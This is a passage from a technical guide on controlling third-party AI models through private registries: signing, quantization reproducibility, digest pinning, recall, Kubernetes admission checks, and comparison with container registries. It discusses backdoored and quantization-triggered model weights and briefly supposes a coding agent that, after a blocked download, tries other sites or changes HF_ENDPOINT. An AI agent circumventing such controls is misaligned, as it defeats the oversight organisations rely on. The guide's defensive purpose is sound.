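An attestation can link a converted model to the original. After checking the publisher's signature on the original, if there is one, the registry signs a statement that identifies both models and records that it made the converted one from the original. The statement should list the program and version the registry used, the settings, any other input files, and anything the registry deliberately removed or replaced. The registry should keep the original files and their signature in quarantine so that someone can repeat the conversion.

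Converting weights from pickle to safetensors normally leaves every number the same, so a script can easily check the result by comparing the two sets. Quantization is harder to check because it deliberately changes the numbers.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied this problem in GGUF files. They took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluded two that had no model weights, and looked for the information an outsider would need to reproduce each file exactly. None of the remaining 198 contained all of it. In particular, none described the full software environment used to produce the file, and the GGUF format has no field for this information.

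They then tried to reproduce files from four repositories whose publishers had disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight files they tested matched exactly on ordinary Intel-type processors. The details were the precision at which the publisher had stored each tensor and a compiler setting that affects rounding when a program multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Small rounding differences can change the scales that the quantizer chooses, which changes the bytes in the file.

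If a company downloads a quantized model from a volunteer and cannot reproduce it, that does not show that anyone tampered with it. The company can avoid the problem by quantizing the developer's original weights itself, always with the same stored copy of the software. A second person can then repeat the conversion and compare digests. Liu and Tsai found one compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

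Reproducing a file shows only that nobody tampered with the conversion. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that become harmful when quantized correctly, and repeating the conversion would produce the same harmful model. The behaviour tests therefore have to run on the quantized copy.

### Broadcom's workflow

Broadcom's VMware division documents a workflow that covers many of these steps in the guide to its Private AI Foundation with NVIDIA product. The example is bge-small-en-v1.5, a small embedding model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

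An engineer starts a virtual machine as a sandbox and downloads the model to it. The engineer checks the files' digests, scans them for malware and for dangerous instructions such as those found in pickle files, and confirms that the model runs. The engineer then tests the model's performance and safety for the company's purpose and uploads it to Harbor, the open-source container registry, with the tag "approved". An engineer who wants to deploy the model pulls the version with that tag from Harbor.

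This is a good sequence for a company with no process, and it needs little special software. Harbor stores each version of the model as an immutable revision with its own digest, and uploading the same files twice creates only one revision. If an engineer doesn't specify a tag, VMware's tool does not fetch "latest", as container tools commonly do.

The documented steps do not include a signature or a record of the decision. The digest check shows only that the download matches what the hub offered. The engineer who tests the model can also apply the "approved" tag, so one person can approve a model by mistake. The engineer also logs in to Harbor from the machine that has just run the untrusted model. It would be safer to upload from a different machine and have a second person confirm the approval.

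### When the "approved" tag moves

If an engineer uploads different files under the same model name, Harbor creates a new revision, which the engineer can tag "approved". Suppose the first revision was approved in March and this happens in June. Servers that are already running keep the March revision, but any server that starts or restarts and fetches the model again gets the June revision, even though nobody has changed its settings.

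For an embedding model, this can break a search system without causing any error. The company indexed its documents with the March revision, and the numbers that the June revision produces for a query may not be comparable with those in the index. Users would get worse results, perhaps only on some servers. A malicious June revision would reach the servers in the same way.

Checking the approver's signature does not show that the server has received the right revision if other revisions also have valid signatures. Kliukovkin describes how an attacker who controls the storage could supply an older signed version, perhaps one the organisation had withdrawn, or a different model signed by the same approver. The server therefore has to check that the signature is for the model and version it requested.

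There are three common ways to specify the version.

| What the deployment settings contain | Effect of a new revision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A tag that can move, such as "approved" | Servers get it when they next fetch the model | Anyone allowed to move the tag can change what runs |
| A fixed tag, such as "approved-2026-03" | None until somebody changes the settings | An administrator may be able to lift the restriction and move the tag |
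| The digest | None until somebody changes the settings | People find digests hard to read and compare |

Harbor lets administrators lock tags so that nobody can move them, which prevents most accidents. A digest gives stronger protection because the server can compute it from the files it receives. Even someone with full control of the registry could not supply different files under the same digest.

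People can still use readable tags when they browse the registry. When a team deploys "approved-2026-03", a script can look up the digest once and write it into the deployment settings, with the tag beside it as a comment. Moving to a new model then requires changing those settings, and a colleague can review that like any other change.

### What a frozen copy keeps out

Once a registry fixes a model's digest, the publisher can no longer change the registry's copy. This would have helped against Mir2k's GGUF models, whose hidden program had no trigger until the account changed their chat templates on 26 November 2026.

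A registry that froze either model before that date would have kept the hidden program but never received the trigger. ThreatRoundup confirms that earlier downloads contain the program without the trigger. A server that tracked the model by name could have received the new template the next time it fetched the files.

This protection depended on the attacker's timing. The models from the other account, timdedid, already had malicious templates, so freezing one of them would have preserved the attack. Removing hidden data on import is still worthwhile, because an attacker who found another way to run one short command on the machine could start Mir2k's program.

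A frozen copy can also outlast the original. KIberblick reports that the copy of a timdedid model in Ollama's library was still available on 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled the original, and that its page showed 173 downloads.

Freezing a model also keeps fixes from arriving automatically. A developer may correct a chat template that formats tool calls wrongly, repair a tokenizer, or release weights that refuse dangerous requests more often, but the registry will keep serving the old version. Somebody has to follow each publisher's announcements and start a new review for each fix.

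Suppose a publisher issues six updates a year, one of which fixes a serious fault, and a review takes ten days. The company then runs with a known, fixable fault for about ten days a year. Accepting every update immediately would avoid this delay, but a malicious update would reach all the company's servers at once. For most models, the delay seems well worth accepting. When an update is urgent and changes only three lines of a template, a reviewer can read the changes and approve them the same day.

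Freezing a model also has fewer drawbacks than freezing ordinary software, because urgent security fixes are usually for the program that loads the model, which the company can update separately. It should rerun a few tests after each update, since the new version may handle the same model differently.

### Rescanning stored models

A scan result can go out of date even if the file doesn't change. *modelvet* lists several flaws, found in 2025 and 2026, that let malicious files get past PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses. A file that passed before the developers fixed one of these flaws might fail now. The registry should rescan its stored models after every important scanner update, and perhaps monthly as well.

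Rescanning takes little time because the files are already in the registry. Qin and colleagues reported that DITTO takes four seconds per file, so checking 500 pickle files would take about half an hour. Staff would not have to investigate the same false alarms every month, because the registry can record which warnings a reviewer has dismissed for a given digest. Each new scan adds a dated attestation and leaves the model and its earlier signatures unchanged.

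The registry can also search its records for the published digests of malicious files, but this finds only exact copies. If a registry had cleaned one of Mir2k's files on import, the cleaned copy's digest would not be on any published list, and the registry could find the copy only through the attestation linking R₁ to R₀. This is a good reason to record the original digest even when the registry no longer serves the original file.

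Düzgün also published search rules that look for patterns within a file, which can find variants with different digests. Ordinary antivirus software may not be enough. One of Mir2k's files contained a compressed copy of the hidden program, and the compression removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. The other file had about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a tool that examined only the last few kilobytes would have missed it.

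### Recalling a model

If a rescan or a public report shows that an approved model is dangerous, the organisation has to recall it, and deleting it from the registry is not enough. Servers may have their own copies, and somebody could later restore the model from a backup. The approver's signature also remains valid, because the files still match the manifest.

The registry needs a list of digests for withdrawn models, which servers check before loading a model. It could also make each approval expire after a short period, such as 30 days, and renew it automatically. A server that never received the list would then stop accepting a withdrawn model within 30 days. A shorter period would make withdrawals take effect sooner, but a fault in the renewal system could then block every deployment. Staff should keep one copy of each withdrawn model in quarantine for investigators.

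Finding everywhere the model runs is harder. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research that found software's dependencies on models are often implicit and poorly tracked. The registry's download log shows which accounts fetched the model, but a team may have passed it on or built it into a container image. If deployment settings contain digests, staff can search them for the model's digest. If they contain only the tag "approved", staff have to work out which revision the tag pointed to when each server last fetched the model.

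The search also has to cover models made from the recalled one, such as fine-tuned versions and quantized copies. If the registry recorded an attestation for each of these, staff can start at the original and follow the links. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes GUAC, an open-source tool that combines such records into a map that people can search to see what a newly discovered problem affects. A fine-tuned version that a team made on its own server without telling the registry will not appear on the map.

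The response depends on the reason for the recall. If the licence turns out to forbid a use, the team can probably take a few weeks to replace the model. If the file contained malware, the team should disconnect the machine and change any passwords stored there, because the malware may already have run. For a suspected backdoor, the team also needs to check what the model wrote or did while it was in service.

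Replacing a model may not undo its effects. If a company recalled the embedding model in Broadcom's example, the search index would still contain the numbers that model had produced. The team would have to run every document through the new model before search worked properly again.

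## Making the registry the only route to deployment

Signing and recall work only for models that came through the registry. To bring every external model through it, an organisation has to close the other routes. A firewall at the network edge should let only the quarantine service reach public hubs, and an admission check at deployment should let only approved content run.

Most organisations probably don't block the deployment of models that bypass the registry. In *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a conference talk abstract, two Red Hat engineers write that companies sign and verify container images but "almost never" AI models (Ayushi and Sharma, 2026). They give no figures, and there seem to be no published measurements of how many of a company's models pass through its registry.

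### Blocking and redirecting downloads

The simplest step is to block the hubs' addresses. Pearcy suggests blocking Hugging Face across the company, so that data scientists have to use the request form. But people can also get models from Kaggle, Ollama's library, GitHub and ordinary websites, and few companies could block GitHub. On servers, companies can block every outside address except the few that an application needs. Developers need most of the web on their laptops, so the block will be weaker there.

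Blocking the public hub also breaks programs that expect to reach it. Hugging Face's client library takes the hub's address from a setting called HF_ENDPOINT. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the default is the public site, and organisations with a private hub can change it. JFrog's *Use Models in Your Code* shows a developer setting it to the company's own server and adding an access token, after which the usual Python code for loading a model still works. Pulp is an open-source project for storing software packages, and its *HF CLI integration* puts the same setting in a container's configuration, so an operations team can redirect an application without editing its code.

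Redirection alone does not force developers to use the registry. Anyone who can change the setting can point it back to the public hub, and the setting has no effect on a program that downloads from a fixed web address. Redirection works best together with a block on direct downloads, so that the direct route fails and the approved route needs no extra effort. The internal address should lead to the store of approved copies. If it leads to a caching proxy without strict rules, developers can still get nearly any model on the hub.

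### Carrying models into isolated networks

Some organisations run AI on networks with no internet connection. Cloudera's *Downloading and uploading Model Repositories for an air-gapped environment* (2025) describes how to bring a model into one. An administrator runs a script on a connected machine to download the model from Hugging Face or NVIDIA's catalogue, and transfers the files manually. The same script then uploads them to the storage the registry uses, and a separate request creates the registry entry.

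The isolation stops applications from downloading models on their own, but it does not make the imported models safer. The upload folder's name, "secured-models", refers to where the files are stored, not to whether anyone has checked them. The organisation has to add its own scans and tests between the download and the upload.

The script's documented options let the administrator specify a model's name but not a commit, so the administrator gets whatever version is current. The script also downloads every file in the repository, including any old pickle file alongside the safetensors version. Staff should remove the files they don't need, record the digests of the rest, and check that the digests still match after the transfer.

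Cloudera says the connected machine might be a bastion host, a guarded computer through which administrators enter a closed network. If that machine can reach the internet and the internal storage at the same time, anyone who can log in may be able to import a model without review.

### What happens during an admission check

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many servers, can check each request before it starts a program. Kyverno is an open-source tool for writing such checks. Based on Kyverno's *Sigstore*, a check on a container image runs roughly as follows.

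1. A team asks Kubernetes to start a pod, which is one or more containers that run together. Kyverno reads which images the pod needs.
2. If the request gives a tag, Kyverno looks up the digest and writes it into the request. Moving the tag later won't change what this pod runs.
3. Kyverno fetches the image's signature or attestations from the registry.
4. It verifies them with the keys named in the policy and compares the attestations with the policy's conditions. One example requires that at least one of two named people reviewed the code. A policy for models could require an approval for the intended use.
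5. If everything matches, Kubernetes admits the pod. Otherwise it refuses the pod and reports which rule failed.
6. The organisation logs the digest, the decision and the reason.

A single controller can run this check for a whole cluster before any server downloads the image (Kubernetes, 2023). In the procedure described there, however, an administrator first has to mark each namespace, or section of the cluster, that needs checking. A team working in an unmarked namespace would avoid the check.

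A policy can also report violations without blocking them. In Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, the example that requires a vulnerability scan uses "Audit" mode, which lets a pod start even if it violates the policy. This is useful for the first few weeks because it shows how many deployments would fail and gives the company a first estimate of its coverage, but somebody then has to switch the policy to "Deny" to block violations.

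The company also has to decide what happens if the checking software stops working. Kyverno's examples are configured to refuse requests in that case. This is safer, but during an outage, Kubernetes could not replace pods that had crashed on a broken server.

### Which serving systems can check models

Kyverno's image checks cover a model only if it is in a container image or packaged like one. Many models reach the server in other ways.

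Kubernetes can now attach a model to a pod as an image volume, a read-only folder whose contents come from a container registry. Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* lists this feature as stable and on by default in version 1.36. CNCF's *How OCI artifacts will drive future AI use cases* (2025) notes that several containers can then share one copy of a large model, and existing tools can sign the model. But Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), the design proposal for image volumes, warns that existing admission checks need updating because the model's address is in a different part of the request. An outdated policy might verify the serving program but miss an unsigned model. An administrator can check for this gap by trying to deploy an unsigned test model.

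For models stored as ordinary files, Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the model validation operator. When someone creates a pod with a particular label, the operator adds a container that runs first and verifies the model's signature. If verification fails, the main program does not start. The verification runs after Kubernetes has accepted the pod, so it is not an admission check. Sigstore called the operator an alpha version and planned to add an admission check later.

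The label is the main weakness, since a team that leaves it off gets no verification. Settings on a pod can also override the central ones and allow unsigned files, according to an unofficial copy of the documentation for Sigstore's *model-validation-operator*. The company therefore needs another policy that requires the label and forbids these overrides. Ayushi and Sharma use Kyverno policies alongside the operator to block programs that refer to unsigned models. The model's folder should also be read-only, or someone could replace a file after the check.

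Red Hat offers the operator for OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes. In July 2026, *RHSA-2026:37286* (2026) still listed the operator as a Technology Preview, and Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Technology previews* advises against using previews in production. Red Hat's command-line tool for signing and verifying models had become generally available the month before (*RHSA-2026:24483*, 2026). A cautious customer could therefore run a supported check from a script, but had to make sure every deployment used the script.

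KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes, can load models from cloud storage, Git, any web address or Hugging Face. KServe's *Deploy InferenceService with model from Hugging Face Hub* shows that a Hugging Face address can omit the commit. KServe's storage page covers the passwords and certificates needed to access storage, but lists no signature check for the model.

A company that uses KServe can combine an admission policy that refuses any model address outside the registry with a custom download step that verifies the signed manifest before the server starts. Kyverno, which can enforce the admission policy, finds image addresses in pods automatically, but an administrator has to specify where to look in other kinds of request. These Kubernetes tools don't apply on an ordinary virtual machine, so the script that launches the model should verify the manifest there.

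### Ways around the registry

Most of the common ways around the registry get past one of the two controls but not the other.

| Way around | Block at the network edge | Check at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inside a container image or installer | Stops downloads during the company's own builds, but not weights that arrive inside a supplier's product | Stops it only if the policy covers the contents |
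| A library downloads a default model on first use | Stops it | Usually misses it, because the download comes later |
| Someone adds an adapter to an approved model | Stops a download from the hub | Stops it if the check covers every file the server loads |
| A team fine-tunes an approved model | Does not apply | Stops it until someone approves the new version |
| Someone brings a file on a laptop | Misses it | Stops it on servers, but not on the laptop |
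| A coding agent fetches a model | Stops it if the agent's machine is behind the block | Stops it on servers |

A signature on a container image does not show which models are inside. A policy can require a signed list of the image's contents, but this works only if the list includes models. A simpler rule is to ban model weights from the company's own images, since teams can now attach a model as a separate volume. Buyers of commercial software have to ask the supplier which models the product contains and whether it downloads others.

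Saraf and Balassiano found open-source code whose default values name hub models that an attacker could take over. A developer may never notice these defaults. They recommend searching code for model names, including those in default values and comments. Running each application on a test machine that cannot reach the hub also helps. A hidden download will then usually fail during testing instead of in production, if the test uses the feature that needs the model.

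An adapter's extra weights change how a model behaves, so approving the base model does not cover the adapter. KServe can fetch files for one service from several addresses, so the base model could come from the registry and the adapter from elsewhere. If a team merges an adapter into the model, the registry should treat the result as a new model. Ayushi and Sharma list merged and quantized models among the cases where verification still fails.

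A team may produce several fine-tuned versions of a model a day, and it would be unreasonable to send every one for review. The company could let teams run them freely on an isolated development cluster and require approval only for production. An automated job can record which approved model each version came from and repeat the behaviour tests.

**Laptops.** Neither control prevents an employee from downloading a model at home and running it there without involving a company server. The fake OpenAI model that HiddenLayer found did its damage on users' own computers. Companies that manage their laptops can send all traffic through the company network, even from home, or give developers a remote machine for experiments.

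A coding agent with terminal access could download a model in the middle of a larger task, without the developer having chosen it. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes a terminal tool for downloading files from the hub, which the agent could use to do this. There seem to be no measurements of how often this happens. The agent often has the same permissions as the developer, so if the download fails, it might try another website or change HF_ENDPOINT. It is safer to run the agent in a sandbox where the registry is the only reachable source of models.

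Some models will still bypass the registry. JFrog's catalogue includes a page for finding AI models and services that a company uses but does not manage in the catalogue. The firewall's log of blocked requests is also worth checking, because it shows which teams are trying to reach a hub directly.

### Models reached through an API

Many organisations also use models that they never download. The application sends text through an API to a model on the provider's servers, so the organisation has no file to scan or freeze. The provider can change the model, its built-in instructions or its filters while the name in the customer's code stays the same. Some providers offer dated versions, but the customer has no digest to confirm that a version hasn't changed.

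The organisation can control the connection by sending all requests through a gateway. In JFrog's sample code, the application uses OpenAI's standard client library with the address of JFrog's gateway and a JFrog key, so developers do not need the provider's key. JFrog says the gateway tracks and audits the traffic once an administrator has allowed a model for a project. A gateway can also remove confidential data before a request leaves the company. The firewall has to block all other traffic to the providers' addresses, or a developer with a personal key can bypass the gateway.

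The registry's admission check can confirm that a server received the exact files that reviewers tested. A gateway can confirm that an approved project sent a request to an approved service, but not that the service is still running the model the company tested. To look for changes, the company can send the same few hundred test prompts every week and investigate if the answers get noticeably worse. This may catch a broad change in quality, but probably not a change that affects only rare requests.

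A model used through a provider's API cannot run a malicious pickle file on the customer's servers, but its answers and the data the company sends still carry risk. It is best to report API models separately when measuring coverage. Otherwise, a company with 20 downloaded models, all in the registry, and 30 API models could claim full coverage while having no fixed copy of most of the models it uses.

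The gateway also does not cover commercial products that call a model from the supplier's own servers. The customer then has to rely on a contract that specifies which models the supplier may use and when the supplier must announce a change.

### How much coverage is worth

For downloaded models, let c again be the share of harmful ones that go through the registry, and d the share of those that the registry stops. If nothing stops the others, the share of harmful models that reaches deployment is

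1 − c × d.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from measurements.

| Coverage (c) | Detection (d) | Harmful models that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 28% |
| 90% | 95% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 80% | 20.8% |
| 99% | 95% | 6% |

Improving detection seems to help much more here mostly because the table raises it by 15 percentage points and coverage by only 9. Starting from the first row, one extra point of detection stops another 0.9% of harmful models, compared with 0.8% for one extra point of coverage. The better investment therefore depends mostly on cost. For malicious code in pickle files, 95% detection looks achievable with existing scanners. For backdoors in the weights, no known test comes close to 95% against an attacker who can choose any trigger, so better coverage is probably the cheaper improvement. Each factor also limits the other. At 90% coverage, for example,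 even perfect checks would let 10% of harmful models through.

Blocking at the network edge and checking at deployment raise coverage most when they miss different models. Suppose 30% of external models would bypass the registry without either control, and each control alone would stop 80% of those. Then 1.2% of all external models would get past both controls if the two miss models independently, and 6% would if they miss the same ones. The real figure would probably be somewhere in between, because a supplier's product with a model inside can get past both.

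A company that estimates c by counting all its models will probably overestimate it, because the models that bypassed the registry are likely to be riskier than average. Some are models that a reviewer rejected but the team still wanted. Others are defaults that nobody consciously chose, or came from a page whose author told users to download the files directly.

Suppose 90% of all external models go through the registry, but those that go around it are three times as likely to be harmful. The share of harmful models that the registry sees is then

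0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3) = 75%.

With 80% detection, 40% of harmful models would get through, compared with 28% if both groups were equally risky. A sensible place to start looking for models that bypassed the registry is its list of rejected models. If the list includes the models' digests, staff can search the company's servers for exact copies.

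## How model registries compare with container registries

Organisations controlled container images through private registries well before they did so with AI models, and the steps for models closely follow the older practice. A company with a working container registry can reuse its storage, access control, signing and admission checks for models. Its process for finding and fixing flaws will help much less, because that process depends on information that nobody has about a model's weights.

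### How organisations control images

Developers usually build an application on top of a public container image, such as a basic Linux system. In a controlled setup, a few administrators copy approved public images into a private registry. Scanners check the copies for known flaws, the organisation signs those that pass, and an admission check refuses images from anywhere else. Organisations do this partly for security and partly because a public image may have an unsuitable licence or an author who stops maintaining it.

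The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the standard guidance, *Application Container Security Guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017), and its website listed no revision as of March 2026. NIST's summary, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), describes three stages. First, developers build an image, and testers and security staff examine that exact image. The organisation then signs it and sends it to a registry. Finally, servers fetch and run it. To fix a running container, developers build and test a new image and replace the old container instead of repairing it in place.

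Governments have since turned parts of this into rules. ATO Pathways' copy of the US defence *Container Platform Security Requirements Guide* requires registries to refuse any image not on an authorised list. In Singapore, GovTech's *Container Security* tells government agencies to block any image in which a scan finds a critical or high-severity flaw.

That rule works because image scanners give fairly definite results. A scanner first builds a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the software in the image, usually from the records that package managers leave when they install something. It then looks up each item's name and version in public databases of known flaws, which give each flaw's severity and often the version that fixes it.

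For example, the Heartbleed flaw of 2014 affected versions 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A scanner that finds version 1.0.1f in an image can report Heartbleed without analysing any code. It can also recommend the remedy, installing version 1.0.1g.

Scanners also report flaws that do not matter in practice, perhaps because the application never uses the affected function. Suppliers can explain this in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, which records whether a known flaw affects their product. NVIDIA publishes such documents for a container image that runs language models. The customer supplies the model separately, so neither the scan results nor NVIDIA's documents cover it.

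### Iron Bank

The US Defense Department's Iron Bank applies this practice on a large scale. Platform One, an Air Force software programme, runs it as a central store of over 1,000 hardened images (images with tightened security settings). According to Platform One's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each image comes with an SBOM, a signature, and the results of scans for known flaws, viruses and exposed passwords. Iron Bank rebuilds its images every 24 hours with updated operating system packages, or more than 365,000 builds a year.

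Companies and other contributors supply the build instructions, and Iron Bank runs them. Contributors must list every file that the build downloads, with its address and digest. Platform One's *Pipeline Basics* describes an automatic check for instructions that pull images from registries other than Iron Bank and the platform's own. If a scan finds a flaw, the contributor has successive deadlines to explain it, reduce the risk and fix it.

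Platform One says that Iron Bank "does not authorize or approve containers at this time", although it is sometimes described as a store of approved images. Iron Bank publishes an assessment, which each defence programme uses to seek its own authorisation. It also doesn't run or test the images. If a model registry divided the work in the same way, the user's organisation would have to test the models' behaviour and make the decision about intended use.

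Iron Bank also publishes updates before reviewers have finished checking them. Platform One's *ABC/ORAs Update* announced this change in 2022 and described an unverified image as one "we haven't gotten to yet". Presumably there were more updates than the reviewers could handle. Publishing first is reasonable for images, because an update usually removes known flaws and a delay leaves users with the old ones. A model registry shouldn't copy this policy, because a new version of a model may be no safer than the last. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in November 2026 were all less than a week old.

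### Azure's quarantine mode

Azure Container Registry, Microsoft's service for storing container images, has an optional mode that closely resembles the quarantine step for models. According to Azure's *Use container image quarantine pattern*, once an administrator switches it on, by default nobody can pull a newly pushed image until an external security tool has checked it and marked it "Passed". Azure does not check images itself, so the customer has to connect a tool that supports the feature.

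Quarantine mode was still a preview feature in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions*. Azure recommended using it in December 2020, so it appears to have been in preview for more than five years. In *Implementing Quarantine in Azure Container Registry*, a September 2023 post on Microsoft's forum, Ramos asked how to use the feature after finding no documentation. Another user replied that development "seems to have stagnated".

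Heberle (2025) posted the most detailed complaint, *disable quarantine from container registry*, on the same forum on 7 August 2025. Heberle reported that quarantine had blocked a production release for over 48 hours and that every deployment failed with a message that the image was quarantined. Heberle had checked the permissions, switched off a separate signing policy and tried the administrator's credentials, but could not find a setting to turn quarantine off. Microsoft's security product, Defender for Cloud, showed as off, so there may have been no connected tool to mark the images as passed.

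A forum moderator working for Microsoft told Heberle to release the image with a command that begins "az acr quarantine". Ramos had received similar advice two years earlier. But Microsoft's *az acr*, the official list of commands for the service, contained no such command in February 2026. The answer to Ramos also recommended turning on quarantine with a command that controls signing. Neither thread shows whether the advice worked.

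Two forum threads are little evidence of how common the problem is, but the mistake would be easy to make because security products encourage people to turn on quarantine. Palo Alto Networks' *Azure Container Registry (ACR) Does Not Have a Quarantine Policy Enabled* describes a rule that reports a missing quarantine policy as a medium-severity misconfiguration. A team might turn quarantine on to clear that warning without connecting a scanner, and the next release would then fail.

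The same could happen in a model registry if a scanner crashed or could not handle a large file. Staff need an alert when a model has waited too long, and a named person should be able to release it by hand and record why.

A company can also get the effect of quarantine from more established features. It can keep new models in one repository and approved models in another, give production servers access only to the second, and copy a model across once somebody approves it. Microsoft has made permissions for individual repositories generally available in Azure, which also has a fully supported command for copying an image between registries. The copy keeps the same digest, so the approval still applies.

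### Point by point

| | Container image | External model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | An application with its libraries and settings | Weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and sometimes code |
| Typical size | Tens of megabytes to a few gigabytes | Under a gigabyte to hundreds of gigabytes, occasionally terabytes |
| Address | Digest of a manifest | Digest of a manifest, if the registry makes one |
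| What a scanner looks for | Components with known flaws, malware and exposed passwords | Code that runs on loading, hidden data and altered templates |
| Rebuilding from source | Usually possible | Rarely possible, because few publishers release the training data |
| How fixes arrive | Somebody updates a package and rebuilds the image | The publisher releases new weights, or the user changes model |
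| Versions held | Many, because of frequent rebuilds | Few |
| Meaning of "vulnerable" | Contains a component with a published flaw | No agreed meaning for the weights |

The number of versions affects how thoroughly people can review them. A company that rebuilds 200 container images every night and keeps each build for 30 days holds 6,000 versions, too many to examine by hand. If the same company has 30 models and keeps two versions of each, it holds 60, so reviewers can spend hours on each model. This extra time is useful because automatic scanning can establish less about a model than about an image.

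Models can be signed the same way as images, but a model may stay in use after its signing system is retired. Microsoft will retire Docker Content Trust, the older signing system in its container registry, on 31 March 2028, and tells customers to move to the newer Notary Project. An image that is rebuilt every night can get a new signature at the next build, but a model approved in 2026 may still be running in 2028 with its original one. The company using it would need to sign it again, ideally while the old tools can still confirm that nobody has changed it.

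### Weights have no list of components

An image scanner can look up OpenSSL 1.0.1f because the image contains a separate piece of software with that name and version. A model's weights have no such parts for a scanner to look up, because training adjusts the numbers together. No particular block of them is the component that writes code or the one that came from a certain website.

A publisher can write an inventory for a model that names its base model, training datasets and software. A scanner cannot confirm this inventory from the weights the way it can often confirm a container image's SBOM by examining the files. Even from a correct inventory, a company can learn little about how the model behaves. If a popular dataset turns out to contain poisoned documents, the company can use inventories to find the models whose publishers say they used it, but it still has to test whether each one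 learned the backdoor.

This advantage of images is limited, because their scanners can also miss a backdoor. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered one in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in many Linux systems, after noticing that remote logins were unusually slow. A scanner that looked up XZ Utils in a database of known flaws the day before his discovery would not have found the backdoor.

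The backdoor was in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, so once this was public, any organisation could search its images for those two versions and replace them. Doing the same for a backdoor in a model's weights would be much harder, because no version number follows the backdoor into other models. A search by digest misses fine-tuned and quantized copies unless somebody recorded which model they came from.

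The Protect AI database mentioned earlier is one of the public databases of suspicious models. It lists whole models, and many of its flags concern unsafe files. A company could not use it to find out whether a newly fine-tuned model had inherited a backdoor from its base model.

"Vulnerable" also means something different for a model than for a container. A published flaw in OpenSSL is in the code whether or not anyone exploits it, and experts can give it a severity score that applies reasonably well to most users. A language model may produce insecure code in response to one request in 500, and how serious that is depends on whether anyone runs the code. Testers can probably make almost any conversational model misbehave with enough effort, so a rule that blocked every model with a known weakness would leave very few to deploy.

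An image scanner may report no flaws in a packaged model because an image that contains only weights and a few small files may have no software packages for it to find. The image would then satisfy GovTech's rule, and a tool connected to Azure's quarantine mode might mark it as passed. Staff who saw the same pass mark beside a web server and a language model could reasonably assume that somebody had checked both. A registry should either run a model scanner on such images or label them as unscanned.

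The company should still use an image scanner on the program that runs the model. That program is ordinary software with listed components, and image scanners are good at reporting flaws like those found in Hugging Face's Transformers and Diffusers libraries in 2026.

### Repairing and rebuilding

An organisation can often fix a flaw in a container image without the original author by changing the version of one package in the build instructions, rebuilding the image and running the application's tests. A central repository can do this once for everyone. In Federal News Network's *Platform One looks to enhance, build on software factory services* (2024), Major Matthew Jordan, Platform One's chief of product, says the programme patches software in its own repository so that downstream users can easily benefit.

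An organisation can replace the supplier of an image and keep the software. In 2026, Platform One's *Release notes* described moving the database in one of its software bundles from a discontinued image to an Iron Bank image. Both contained PostgreSQL, a free database program that anyone can package. The move came with a major new version of PostgreSQL, and existing installations needed attention.

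The equivalent for a model would be to retrain it without the fault, which usually requires training data the publisher never released and far more computing power than most users have. A company can fix the parts around the weights, such as a chat template or a tokenizer setting. If the fault is in the weights, it can fine-tune the model and hope the fault disappears, but no current test can prove that a backdoor is gone. In most cases, the company will have to use another model, remove the permissions that make the fault dangerous, or wait for the publisher to fix it.

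Container images and models need opposite update policies. Chandramouli and colleagues say organisations can keep their software current by configuring their systems to pull the newest version of each image. An image that is not updated becomes less safe as people discover flaws in its components. Unchanged model weights do not accumulate known flaws in this way, although someone may discover a backdoor or an attack that works on them. It is therefore better to pin a model to a fixed digest and update it after a review.

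Model registries and container registries differ in degree. XZ Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 were new releases when Freund found the backdoor, so it endangered people who had updated quickly. Many companies also pin their container images by digest and have a program propose updates for a colleague to approve. The procedure for models is much the same, but container updates are proposed more often, and tests can decide most of them.

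### Storing models in a container registry

An ordinary container registry can store models because the standard format, maintained by the Open Container Initiative (OCI), now allows content other than runnable images. An OCI artefact has a manifest that lists each piece with its type, size and digest, and a piece can be any file. VMware's arrangement in Harbor stores each model as a repository, each revision as an artefact, and each file as a layer.

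Container registries can save a lot of space by storing a layer once even if several images use it. This is why deleting an image from Azure's registry may not free any storage. If each file of a model is a layer, two revisions that differ only in the chat template can share the same weights, so correcting the template of a 140-gigabyte model would add a few kilobytes of storage.

Tools package models in two main ways. Red Hat's ModelCar format puts the model's files inside an ordinary container image, which KServe can run beside the program that serves the model. Other tools, such as the open-source KitOps, create an artefact that holds the files but is not meant to run. KitOps packs the model with related code, settings and datasets. ModelPack, hosted by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) alongside Kubernetes and Harbor, specifies a common layout so that one company's tools can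 read artefacts made with another's. Kubernetes can mount packaged models as the read-only image volumes described earlier, although support for artefacts other than images may depend on the underlying container software.

There seem to be no published figures on how many organisations use any of these formats. The New England Research Cloud's guide *Deploying a Llama model with KServe* recommends ModelCar because users give the platform an address and it fetches the model, so they do not have to download it from Hugging Face and upload it again.

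That convenience also creates another way to bypass the private registry. The guide's sample address points to a Llama model in what appears to be an individual's account on Quay, Red Hat's public container registry, and it uses a tag where a digest would be safer. This is fine for a tutorial, but a company that used such an address in production would be running a copy it had not reviewed, and blocking Hugging Face at the firewall would not prevent that.

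Packaging also affects which digest an approval refers to. A layer has the same digest as the file if the tool stores the file unchanged, but not if the tool puts it into an archive first. With an archive, the company can still sign the artefact's manifest, but it needs a record that links the manifest to the files its reviewers tested. If a server unpacks the archive, a program that later loads the files cannot check them against the layer's digest and needs the digest of each file.

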